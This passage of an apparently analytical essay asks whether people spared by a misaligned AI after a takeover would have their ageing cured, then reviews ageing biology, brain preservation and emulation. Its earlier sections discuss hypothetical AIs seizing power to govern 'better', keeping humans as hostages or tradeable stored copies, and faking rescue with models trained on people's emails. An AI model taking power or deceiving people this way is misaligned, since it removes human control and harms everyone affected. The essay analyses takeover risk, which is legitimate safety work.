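People conserve tigers by protecting habitats and breeding populations, but they don't usually try to extend any particular tiger's life. An AI with the same attitude could preserve humanity while each person still died at about 80. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car replaced them. Horses survive today because some people enjoy having them around, which doesn't require any one horse to live for centuries.

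Under presentism and necessitarianism, this motive could produce an outcome barely better than extinction. If an AI kept ten thousand people as a breeding population, more than 99.999% of those alive at the takeover would be dead. If it restarted humanity from genetic data instead, all of them would be dead. On an impersonal view, either outcome might be good, because a large and happy population could follow.

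An AI might also have the opposite attitude. One participant in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* likes chickens, wishes them well and would spend a large fraction of their own resources to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. An AI that felt this way about humans might give life-extending treatment to everyone alive and see no need for births. Existing people would then live longer than in the other cases, and humanity would end when they died, as in Parfit's thousand-year case.

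An AI that cares about human welfare in general wouldn't necessarily extend lives either. A totalist AI, for example, would be indifferent between extending people's lives and replacing them with new people at the same level of welfare. It would prefer to extend lives only for some further reason, such as preventing the suffering that ageing causes.

### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive because someone else cared. It could meet aliens who would give it something in exchange for living humans. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reason the same way. Greenblatt gives a 75% chance that some kind of trade would make it worthwhile for AIs to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. This figure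 assumes that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. He gives a 35% chance that AIs would spend that much purely because they cared about people.

If the AI sells the people it spares, what happens to them depends on the buyer. A commenter suggests that some buyers would want humans kept in stasis, unchanged from the day of the takeover, and might value them as curiosities rather than care about their welfare. When the AI first has to decide what to do with people, it won't know who the buyers are. Scanning everyone would let it later run the scans, rebuild bodies or sell copies to several customers. Living people in a preserved solar system would appeal to fewer buyers. Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people themselves considered about as bad as death.

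Storage could give people many more life-years or none, because a stored copy doesn't live until someone runs it, after which it might live for a very long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another participant, sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Even if the yearly risk of losing the copies were one in a billion, they would have a 37% chance of lasting that long. Later sections discuss whether such scans are feasible and whether the person who wakes up is the one who was scanned.

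A buyer who cared about human welfare would be much better for the survivors. Greenblatt's possible buyers include humans in other branches of the universe, which exist under some interpretations of quantum physics. They would presumably want people here to have the medicine they would want for themselves.

### Training that partly works

Developers train AI systems to be helpful, and some of that helpfulness might persist in a system that later takes power. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that instruction-following could carry over to situations very different from training. Models that learned to follow instructions on a narrow task, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming. The essay makes a similar point about evolution, noting that most people still want children despite the invention of condoms.

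However, the essay is about how to avoid a takeover by a misaligned AI, and custody begins after one. A takeover would mean that training had failed in at least one important way, so optimism about training in general doesn't apply directly to the AI in charge. But the failure might have little to do with medicine. An AI could seize power because it thought it could look after people better than their governments did. It would be misaligned, since its developers never intended that, but it might still cure everyone within a decade.

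Soares and Yudkowsky argue against relying on an AI to do this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an AI that behaves kindly 95% of the time is not 95% kind, because many reasons for behaving kindly don't lead to a good future for humans. Even if an AI cared slightly about free people getting what they want, its other preferences would distort that concern. Human conservationists with enough power might remove agonising parasites and child-killing mosquitoes from nature, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make changes of its own.

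They offer several illustrations, which they don't intend as predictions. One AI grants any wish without safeguards, and humanity dies the first time someone wishes for its destruction. Anyone could ask this AI for a cure for ageing, but the cure would be almost worthless, because if one person in a billion made the fatal wish each year, there would be about eight such wishes. Another AI digitises everyone and leaves them to themselves in a simulated world. The first people to master the simulation become dictators until the stars die out, so lives there are extremely long and probably awful.

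The AI does not withhold treatment in either case. An AI willing to redesign people is likely to be willing to stop them ageing, so distorted caring is less of a threat to how long people live than to how well they live and whether they remain the same people. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI changes them, without informed consent, into an extremely different person.

He also disputes how narrow the target is, because he thinks AIs are reasonably likely to end up with a small preference for respecting what existing agents want, even if developers make no more effort than commercial pressure demands. Humans have such a preference, even though it is a small fraction of all possible motives. A critic responds that this generalises from a single example, and that minds with a different history should have different desires. The critic also asks why, if the preference arises so easily,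 developers couldn't solve the whole problem by strengthening it.

Soares and Yudkowsky are right that "caring a little" covers a huge range of motives, and their examples show how badly some of them could turn out. But the examples don't show what fraction of these motives would turn out badly. We would need that fraction to estimate the probability that an AI would extend the lives of people it spares, and for now we can only guess at it by intuition, because nobody has built such an AI.

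### Medicine that people buy

Some economists and bloggers expect people to keep their property even after AIs surpass them at everything. Those people could then buy life-extending treatment even if no AI cared about them. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will make wages collapse, possibly below the level needed to survive. They still expect most people to become vastly better off, because people also have income from investments and medicine will advance rapidly. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this optimistic conclusion.

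In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson compares humans living among robots to retirees choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. He thinks that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to humans, human savings could buy a comfortable place in a vast, rich universe.

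Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs inside the property system would have their own reasons to protect it, since an AI that considered robbing humans would have to ask whether it might be robbed next. The AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) also argues that killing or robbing humans would undermine a system extremely valuable to the AIs. This seems most persuasive if each generation of AIs expects a better one to overtake it, because an AI that will soon be obsolete has good reason to want the law to protect obsolete owners.

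*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that under today's law humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though both would lose heavily from the conflict. It contends that if AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small deals, and each would have something to lose by attacking.

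History suggests that AIs could exclude humans without endangering one another's property. British settlers in Tasmania, a case discussed on AXRP, respected one another's property while dispossessing the people already living there. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that colonial powers constantly fought each other and still took over other people's land. Assadi's argument works only if AIs cannot agree on a clear line between themselves and humans, or doubt that the line would hold.

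Greenblatt's estimates are also an imperfect fit because they exclude peaceful transfers in which AIs acquire power through deals with humans that they largely honour. He doesn't count these as takeovers. In custody, people would keep their property only because the AI chose to respect it, and it could stop doing so at any time.

If the AI did respect human property, lifespan would depend on wealth. People with investments could pay for treatment. Those who had lived on wages would need cheap medicine, public support or generous relatives before they died of old age. Superintelligent production might well lower the price enough to make this a small problem. But legal protection of property does not guarantee a low price, because the owner of a cure can charge whatever people will pay.

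### Reasons to withhold treatment

Even an AI that wished people well might hesitate to extend everyone's life. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived to 73, there would be about 110 million births a year. If they lived for 1,400 years, there could be fewer than six million. An AI would have to restrict births severely, let the population grow or allow people to keep dying. Growth would solve the problem only temporarily, because at 1% a year the population would become more than a million times larger over 1,400 years and would eventually exhaust any fixed share of resources.

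An AI would restrict births if it cared mainly about people who already existed, but might not if it cared about the freedom to have children or about future people for their own sake. It could also let each person choose between having children and living for centuries, in which case some people would choose children and give up most of the extra years they could have had.

If the AI, or a buyer, wanted to preserve people as they were in the 2020s, it might leave ageing untreated as part of what it was preserving. Training could have the same result. Soares and Yudkowsky list, as one possibility, an AI that governs people by the values of the 2020s, however badly those values fit them thousands of years later. Such an AI might treat cancer and heart disease, as doctors do now, but regard growing old as normal. People would then get something like Bostrom's 60-year case. The AI might also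 insist on decades of cautious trials, during which many of the intended patients would die.

Nesov expects an AI to look after people about as well as it can, but he allows that it might avoid solving too many of their problems, because people need challenges that they set themselves. Curing ageing could be one of those challenges. People would go on dying of old age in the meantime, so the AI would have to value human achievement very highly to leave the cure to them.

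An AI that wanted victims or hostages would also have good reason to keep them from dying of old age, so treatment is not always a sign of goodwill. A participant in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asks why an AI that picked up a trace of human kindness couldn't also pick up a trace of the human enjoyment of power over others, or of an enemy's suffering. Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to want to harm people, but notes that one might do so to threaten someone else who cares about them.

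## Whether ageing can be cured

An AI that was willing to treat people would still need a treatment that works, and nobody has one yet. In statistical terms, ageing is a rise in the risk of death. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed in 1825 that adults' mortality hazard grows exponentially with age, a pattern that demographers still call the Gompertz law:

m(t) = αe<sup>βt</sup>

Here m(t) is the hazard at age t, α sets its overall level and β sets how fast it rises. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the law to American men in the 2010s, with α at about 0.000058 and β at about 0.085. The hazard doubles every (ln 2)/β = 8.2 years. A man's yearly risk of death is then 0.17% at 40, 0.95% at 60 and 5.2% at 80.

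The law is only an approximation. It fits these men well from about 40 onwards, but many deaths before then have little to do with age, so demographers often add a constant to the formula to cover them. After 80, recorded death rates rise more slowly than the law predicts, though bad data explain some of this, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*.

### Slowing ageing and stopping it

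The table applies the fitted formula to a man of 40. In every row but the last, only β changes, starting from that day.

| What happens to ageing | Time for the hazard to double | Further years on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 years | 40 |
| It slows by a fifth | 10 years | 47 |
| It slows by half | 16 years | 65 |
| It slows tenfold | 82 years | 174 |
| It stops | never | 575 |
| It reverses to early adulthood and stops | never | 1,400 |

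Halving the speed of ageing would give him 25 more years, while stopping it would give him 535. The difference is so large because the yearly risk of death grows exponentially with age, and slower ageing only delays that growth. At half speed, his risk still reaches 5.2% a year, but at 120 instead of 80. Even a tenfold slowdown would give him less than a third of the years he would get if ageing stopped.

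Curing a single disease does far less. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* estimates that eliminating heart disease would add almost four years to American life expectancy, and eliminating cancer a little over three. A man saved from a fatal heart attack at 75 still has a 75-year-old's risk of cancer, stroke and dementia, and those risks keep doubling. In the formula, even halving his risk of death from every cause at every age from 40 adds fewer than eight years, because it is roughly equivalent to making him one doubling time younger.

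### Damage and repair

Biologists have no agreed theory of why people age, but they know a good deal about what goes wrong. The table lists some of the main kinds of damage, with treatments that researchers have proposed or begun to test.

| Damage | Possible treatment |
|---|---|
| Cells lose the chemical marks that control which genes are active | Resetting the marks (partial reprogramming) |
| Worn-out cells stop dividing and inflame the tissue around them | Drugs that kill those cells (senolytics) |
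| The protective ends of chromosomes shorten | An enzyme that rebuilds them (telomerase) |
| Waste proteins build up inside and between cells | Enzymes or antibodies that clear them |
| Cells die and stem cells stop replacing them | New cells or whole organs |
| Cells accumulate mutations in their DNA | Killing the worst cells, replacing them or editing their genomes |

A drug could also slow the damage without repairing it. Slowing is probably easier, because a single drug can act on a process that affects many tissues, but it does little for someone who is already old. In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) argued for repair instead. He sorted the damage into seven categories and claimed that treatments for all seven looked technically feasible. An advantage of repair is that doctors could repeat it whenever the damage built up again.

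The weakness of treating ageing by repairing damage is that the repairs must cover every kind of damage that can kill. Someone whose doctors repair six kinds of damage can still die of the seventh, just as someone cured of heart disease can still die of cancer. There may also be kinds of damage that build up too slowly to matter within 80 years but would kill people at 200.

### Escape velocity

The first treatments might not have to cure ageing completely. If one gave a 60-year-old another 20 healthy years, researchers would have 20 years to develop the next. *Longevity escape velocity* is the rate of medical progress at which people's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking as they get older.

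De Grey estimated that death rates at every age would have to fall by about 10% a year, because the risk of dying rises by about that much with each year of age at the ages when most people die. For the American men above, the figure is about 8%. A 40-year-old's risk of dying would then stay level, as if he had stopped ageing. If death rates fell by only 2% a year, he would gain eight or nine years.

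Being slightly younger could therefore add centuries to a person's life. De Grey calculated that if the 10% fall continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The older person would already be frail when the early treatments arrived, and would spend years at high risk of death while waiting for better ones.

None of this shows whether anyone will reach escape velocity. In 2004, de Grey thought that, given perhaps $100 million a year, researchers could probably learn within ten years to treble the remaining lifespan of mice already two thirds of the way through their lives. Twenty-two years later, the results below fall well short of that, though his forecast is hard to judge because it depended on the funding. He expected effective rejuvenation in people to take at least 25 years and possibly 100.

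### Results in animals

Rapamycin, which doctors use to stop transplant patients' immune systems from rejecting new organs, is the best-tested drug for slowing ageing. In 2009, a US government programme found that it lengthened the lives of mice even when treatment began at 20 months. At least twelve other groups have since run mouse studies, and *Bench to bedside*, a 2026 review, calls it the most reproducible compound of its kind.

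In *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025) combined rapamycin with trametinib, a melanoma drug. They compared groups of about 100 female and 120 male mice given one drug, both or neither. Median lifespan rose as follows.

| Treatment | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Trametinib | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| Rapamycin | 17.4% | 16.6% |
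| Both | 34.9% | 27.4% |

Mice on both drugs had fewer liver tumours and less inflammation in several organs, including the brain. They did no better than the others at running on a treadmill or balancing on a rotating rod, and rapamycin raised their blood sugar.

The 35% gain in mice may not carry over to people, for whom it would mean 28 more years on an 80-year life. Both drugs also fight cancer, and by the age of two years about half of the untreated females and 70% of the untreated males had liver tumours. Some of the gain may therefore come from delaying cancer, which would be worth much less in people. De Grey also argued that drugs imitating the effects of a restricted diet would not add much more time, in absolute terms, in long-lived species than in short-lived ones, and a third of a mouse's life is only about a year. His argument may apply to rapamycin, which acts on the system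 that cells use to sense nutrients.

Partial reprogramming aims to reverse ageing in cells. Four genes, known as the Yamanaka factors, can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell able to become almost any tissue. Switching them on briefly seems to make a cell younger without erasing its identity. If they stay on too long, the cell can lose its identity and may form a tumour. Many researchers therefore leave out c-MYC, which promotes cancer, and use the other three, called OSK.

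In *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes*, Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues (2024) used viruses to deliver the OSK genes to male mice aged 124 weeks, which they equate to people of about 77. An antibiotic in the drinking water switched the genes on every other week. The untreated mice lived a median of 8.9 more weeks and the treated mice 18.5, an increase of 109%. The treated mice were also less frail.

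That percentage is large partly because the mice had little time left. Measured over a whole life, the median rose from about 133 weeks to 142.5, or 7%, equivalent to about six years for a person. *The long and winding road of reprogramming-induced rejuvenation* describes another experiment that raised median lifespan by 33% using all four genes, but in mice with a genetic defect that makes them age abnormally fast. None of these treatments stopped ageing.

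### Trials in people

There is much less evidence from people. Small studies have found that low doses of rapamycin or a similar drug improve older people's responses to vaccines without severe side effects, according to *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, another 2026 review. These studies were not designed to test whether the drugs extend life. Concerns also remain about what years of treatment would do to metabolism and immunity.

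The first patient received partial reprogramming in 2026 (Ledford, *World-first*, 2026). The treatment, ER-100, delivers OSK to nerve cells at the back of the eye in people with glaucoma or a related disease of the optic nerve. The planned enrolment is about 18 people. The eye is a fairly self-contained place to start, so any harm should stay local, according to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*.

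In October, the developer, Life Biosciences (2026), announced results for the first three patients, all with glaucoma. Each had one injection and then took a daily antibiotic for 56 days to keep the genes switched on. None had a serious adverse event, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two of the three did better on a standard visual field test, with clear improvement at 28% or more of the points tested.

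The safety result is encouraging, although 56 days is too short to rule out cancer. The improvement in vision is weaker evidence because the trial had no untreated group, and people often do better on this test with practice. Even complete success would show only that reprogramming can treat one disease in one small organ, not that it can lengthen a human life.

### Slowing gains in life expectancy

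Population statistics show no sign of an approaching cure. S. Jay Olshansky, a demographer at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), and colleagues studied the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by only six and a half years over that period. In most places, life expectancy recently rose by less than 0.2 years per calendar year. The researchers think it would be optimistic to expect more than 15% of women and 5% of men in any generation to reach 100 this century, as quoted in Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024).

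The Gompertz law explains much of this. Once few people die young, further gains have to come from old age, where death rates are high and rise fast with age. Olshansky and colleagues calculate that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in death rates at every age, which agrees closely with the formula above. They calculate that raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut, but by the formula a cut that large would add more than two years.

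Others see more room for improvement. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* points out that life expectancy is still rising in leading regions of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. In the 1960s, many people thought that progress was nearly over, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease soon raised life expectancy further. The two sides differ by only years, or perhaps a decade or two, of life expectancy, so the gain from custody would barely change if the optimists were right.

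The data do rule out reaching very long lives by continuing to treat one disease after another. They can't show what a treatment for ageing itself would do, because nobody had one between 1990 and 2019. Olshansky and colleagues make this exception themselves, calling radical life extension implausible this century "until it becomes possible to modulate the biological rate of aging". By radical life extension, they mean something far milder than lives of 1,400 years. Their co-author Bradley Willcox thinks treatments for ageing may yield decades of healthy life, though he expects this to take years and perhaps decades, according to his medical school in Hawaii (JABSOM, 2024).

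### Mutations as a ceiling

Some kinds of damage may be much harder to repair than others. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long people would live if medicine cured every part of ageing except somatic mutations, the DNA changes that the body's cells pick up during life.

In their model, each cell gains mutations at a steady rate, and a small fraction of these disable a gene the cell needs to survive. They estimate that this kills 0.24% of the brain's neurons and 0.26% of the heart's muscle cells each year. Neither kind of cell divides, so if K is the number at the start and μ the yearly death rate, the number left after t years is Ke<sup>−μt</sup>. The organ fails when that number falls below a threshold. The brain takes a median of 198 years to reach that point, by which time about 38% of its neurons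 have died. The liver's surviving cells can divide to replace dead ones, so it lasts more than 37,000 years.

If four organs still aged and other risks of death stayed at those of a 30-year-old in Switzerland, the estimated median lifespan would be 156 years, compared with 1,759 if nothing aged. The estimate ranges from 146 to 194 depending on how closely the organs' declines are correlated. A 40-year-old could then expect to live a little over a century more, so the multiplier on remaining years would be about 3 instead of 35.

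Efimov and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because they leave out cancer, mutations that weaken cells without killing them, and every other kind of ageing. But it is an upper bound only if their inputs are right. The hardest input to measure is the chance that a given mutation kills a cell, and the predicted survival times vary by a factor of 10 to 100 across its plausible values. They chose a value near the end of the plausible range that gives the shortest survival times.

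Some evidence also suggests that mutations matter less than the model implies. *Germline burden of rare damaging variants negatively affects human healthspan and lifespan* estimates that the build-up of gene-breaking mutations explains only a small part of the rise in death and disease with age. João Pedro de Magalhães, who studies the biology of ageing, told Science Focus that any limit based on mutations alone is "highly speculative" (*We've found the true limit on how long humans can live*).

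The ceiling also assumes that nobody can transplant organs, replace lost cells or slow the rate of mutation. In the model, halving the rate at which mutations kill neurons doubles the time until the brain fails. Mammals can have lower mutation rates than humans do. Bowhead whales accumulate mutations far more slowly than other mammals, probably in part because their cells make about a hundred times as much of a protein that helps repair broken DNA. The model is therefore good evidence that treatments like today's drugs won't produce lives of many centuries, but weak evidence against a technology that could rebuild a heart or improve DNA repair in every cell.

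### Why the brain is harder

A patient remains the same person after a heart transplant but would presumably become somebody else with a new brain, because memories and character seem to depend on how particular neurons connect to one another. Doctors would have to preserve those connections while repairing the cells.

Reprogramming could help because it acts on neurons without removing them. ER-100 targets neurons in the eye that the body can't regrow, so the trial is more relevant to the brain than it might seem. However, Cano Macip and colleagues did not find high OSK activity in the brains of their mice, probably because too few brain cells received both viruses and too little of the antibiotic reached the brain. *Cognitive rejuvenation in old rats by hippocampal OSKM gene therapy* describes a more direct approach, delivering all four Yamanaka factors to the hippocampus, a region essential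 for memory. It also cites an earlier experiment in which reprogrammed middle-aged mice became better at recognising objects but lived no longer.

Reprogramming changes which genes are active but not the DNA sequence, so it can't undo mutations. It also can't bring back dead neurons. Efimov and colleagues think that replacing neurons may be the only viable way to live past 150, even if the rest of ageing were under control.

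Bostrom imagines curing Alzheimer's disease by regrowing a patient's lost neurons. New neurons might restore the ability to learn and form memories, but they wouldn't bring back an old memory recorded only in the dead cells' connections. Replacing neurons a few at a time, before many die, looks more promising, because the surviving network might shape each new cell to take over from an old one. Nobody knows how well that would work for decades-old memories.

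Replacing neurons as they die would, over a long enough life, replace nearly the whole brain. If 0.24% of the original neurons die each year, 62% of them remain after 200 years and 3% after 1,400. So even the biological route to a very long life may depend on whether a person survives the gradual replacement of their brain.

### What superintelligence would add

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could rejuvenate people, and doesn't work through the biology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought lifespans might double to about 150.

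Amodei supported the figure of 150 partly by pointing out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be on trend. Olshansky's work undermines that step, because the gain from preventing most childhood deaths can't be repeated and the next doubling would have to come from treating ageing. Amodei's claim about the speed of research doesn't depend on the trend, though, and his forecast of five to ten years starts only when sufficiently powerful AI exists.

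AI's most famous success in biology so far is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Knowing a protein's shape helps researchers design a drug that acts on it, but doesn't show what the drug will do to a person over thirty years. Rapamycin and the Yamanaka factors, the basis of the strongest results above, both came from laboratory work that predates AlphaFold.

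A superintelligence could read every result, choose better experiments, run thousands of them at once and design treatments for many kinds of damage in parallel. If it already controlled the world, it wouldn't have to wait for funding or a regulator's permission. These advantages should shorten every stage that people delay by working slowly or disagreeing, but they help less where the delay comes from living tissue.

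Testing whether a treatment lengthens life is slow because researchers have to wait for deaths. Cano Macip and colleagues say that laboratory worms usually live about three weeks and fruit flies 70 days, and that tests in mice take between six months and three years. In people, the same test could take decades.

Researchers hope to avoid the wait with epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA. OSK made the livers and hearts of the treated mice look younger by such a clock. But reprogramming works by resetting such marks, so a younger reading might show only that the marks have changed, not that the animal will live longer.

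A trial would take much less time to detect the effect of a powerful treatment than of a weak one. Suppose that 10,000 people aged 80 join a trial and half of them receive a treatment. At worldwide death rates, about 290 of the untreated half will die in the first year. If the treatment fully rejuvenates people, only three or four of the treated half will die, and the benefit will be obvious within months. If it only halves the speed of ageing from then on, about six fewer people will die in the treated half than in the untreated half, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

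An AI could confirm a real cure quickly. Finding out whether the cure was safe for centuries would take longer, since cancers can appear decades after the treatment that caused them. Nobody has lived past 122, so nobody knows what the body of a 200-year-old would need. De Grey answers that doctors would only have to solve each new problem before it killed the oldest patients. A superintelligence monitoring billions of people would detect new problems early, though it might still be too late for the first people to develop them.

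Delivery would take time too. A pill like rapamycin would be fairly easy to make for eight billion people, but gene therapy would be harder. At the dose per kilogram that Cano Macip and colleagues gave their mice, a 70-kilogram person would need about 20,000 times as much virus as ER-100's first patients received in one eye. The researchers later switched OSK on in several organs of mice with about a tenth of the virus, so the required dose may fall. Treating everyone within a year would still mean treating 22 million people a day. An AI could do that once it had built enough robots and factories.

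### In time for people who are old now

Nothing in biology seems to require an animal's risk of death to rise as it gets older. Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, notes that this pattern varies between species and that the Gompertz law no longer looks like a fundamental law of mortality. A body can use energy to repair itself, and the liver already does so very well. With a superintelligence and a century of work, a cure for most ageing outside the brain seems likely, but a cure for ageing in the brain is more doubtful. A complete cure within ten years of a takeover is possible, but the evidence from mice and people gives little reason to count on it.

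Even if ageing can be cured, a treatment could take ten years or a century to arrive, and most people who are 80 at the takeover would die within ten years. Some of the survivors would have lost memories to dementia by the time a treatment arrived, and a younger body wouldn't restore those memories.

A modest treatment that came early could add far more to old people's lives than its direct effect, because more of them would survive until rejuvenation became available. At worldwide death rates, about 37% of 80-year-olds would survive a ten-year wait for it. If existing drugs, better care and safer homes halved their risk of death throughout the wait, 61% would survive. Halving the risk would add only a few years to each life if no cure followed, but with a cure at the end of the wait, it would raise their average remaining life from about 530 years to 860.

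## Preserving brains and running them as software

An AI that couldn't yet cure ageing could still keep people from dying permanently by preserving their brains or uploading them while it worked on a cure. Someone preserved and later revived in an old body would still need the cure, though it wouldn't matter how long it had taken to develop, and an upload would never need it.

### Stopping a brain from decaying

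A brain that loses its blood supply suffers damage within minutes and decays over the following hours and days. Cold slows the decay, but ordinary freezing causes its own damage because growing ice crystals draw water out of cells and tear the tissue between them.

*Vitrification* cools the brain without forming ice. Technicians wash the blood out through the arteries and pump in a cryoprotectant, an antifreeze such as ethylene glycol, at increasing concentrations until it has replaced much of the water. They cool the brain below about −120°C, where the mixture becomes so thick that it sets like glass. Chemical reactions practically stop at that temperature, so the brain could stay the same for centuries.

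Vitrified proteins keep roughly their natural shape, so the cells could in principle work again after rewarming. But cryoprotectants are toxic at the concentrations needed for vitrification. Water also leaves the brain faster than they can enter it, so the brain shrinks and its fine structure becomes hard to see under a microscope. A large organ can also crack while it cools, or form ice during rewarming if some parts warm more slowly than others.

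In *aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation*, technicians first pump in glutaraldehyde, a chemical that bonds neighbouring proteins together and locks them in place within minutes. This stops decay, so they can add the cryoprotectant slowly enough to avoid most of the shrinkage, and then cool the brain as before. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie say in *What are memories made of?* (2025) that the method preserves the brain's wiring, and they expect it to keep the position and make-up of proteins, fats and DNA as well. The procedure ends all electrical activity and lets the chemical gradients that power neurons run down. It also kills every cell, and nobody knows how to undo the bonds, so the brain is a better candidate for scanning than for revival as living tissue.

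Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy introduced the method in 2015 with whole rabbit and pig brains. The synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another, looked well preserved under an electron microscope. The evidence that vitrified tissue can work again comes from worms and slices of rabbit brain. In one experiment, worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after vitrification and revival. One of the experimenters co-wrote *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the result. *Structural brain preservation* says that slices of rabbit hippocampus keep some correlates of long-term memory through cryopreservation. No one has revived a whole mammal from cryogenic temperatures.

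The most detailed evidence for human brains is a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient and researchers later imaged well enough to see individual synapses. That sample came from a living patient, whereas most people who choose preservation today have to die first. The procedure sometimes starts hours after death, when clots and swelling can keep preservatives out of parts of the brain.

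### Whether the memories would still be there

Preservation can work only if a person's memories and character are stored in the brain's structure and not in its constant activity. Long-term memories probably are. In some heart operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake up with their memories and personalities largely intact. *Structural brain preservation* cites these operations, along with avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold. Short-term memory depends more on activity, so a preserved person would probably not remember what happened just before preservation.

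It is much less clear which structures hold the memories. Dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit, are an obvious candidate, but on mature hippocampal neurons they disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places on rewarming, so something else must store their locations.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists on the question between August and October 2024. They contacted 273 people who had published on the physical basis of memory and 3,830 who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. About 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group responded. Of these 312 people, 230 finished the survey.

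| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neurons' connections and their strengths? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone read at least one specific memory from a snapshot of a whole brain, down to its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that a brain preserved with aldehyde keeps enough information to decode some long-term memories? | Median 41% |
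| How likely is it that such a brain, with recordings only from other members of its species, would be enough for an emulation with the same memories? | Median 40% |
| How likely is an emulation if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells? | Median 62% |

The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 75% and around 10%, so relatively few people gave an answer near the median. The memory researchers were more doubtful, with a median of 30% compared with 50% for the conference group, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. People who find preservation interesting may also have been more likely to reply, and one of the three authors works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has a stake in the subject.

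The survey's 40% estimate is for a laboratory animal and assumes a technically perfect procedure, so it is too high for someone who signs up for preservation today. It fits AI custody better, because an AI could preserve people while they were still healthy, with no delay. The AI could also record from their brains first, which raised the median respondent's estimate by 22 percentage points.

### From a brain to a program

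*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2008) describes how someone might upload a brain, which was then a largely theoretical idea. It distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write exactly like the diarist, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An AI whose goal was only to appear to have saved everyone could train similar models on people's emails.

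The process for a real emulation runs roughly as follows.

1. **Record.** Researchers measure how neurons behave in the living animal, and how they respond when someone switches particular cells on or off.
2. **Scan.** They fix the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
3. **Reconstruct.** Software aligns the images and traces every neuron through thousands of slices, and people correct its mistakes. The product is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which.
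4. **Fit.** Modellers give each neuron equations for how it responds to its inputs, and adjust the unknown numbers until the model behaves like the recordings.
5. **Run and test.** They connect the model to a real or virtual body, then compare it with the animal's behaviour and with recordings that they did not use for fitting.

The cost of scanning and reconstructing neurons has fallen from an estimated $16,500 each for the first worm mapped to about $100 each in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more, because human neurons are far larger than those of a larval fish. The images for one brain would fill at least two zettabytes (two trillion gigabytes). An AI that could use the world's industry could solve these problems of scale by building more microscopes and storage.

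Fitting the model is harder, because an electron microscope shows where a synapse is but very little about the molecules that set its strength, or about how readily each neuron fires. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve synapses, can label some of those molecules. Recording from the living brain could supply the rest, but light scatters too much in a large brain to record from every neuron at once. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that emulating a mouse or a human will require inferring what neurons do from how they look, which nobody can yet do reliably.

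### Worms, flies and mice

The table draws on the figures of Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Neurons | Human neurons for each one | Wiring map | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 290 million | Complete, for several individuals | Under half the neurons, crawling towards a chemical |
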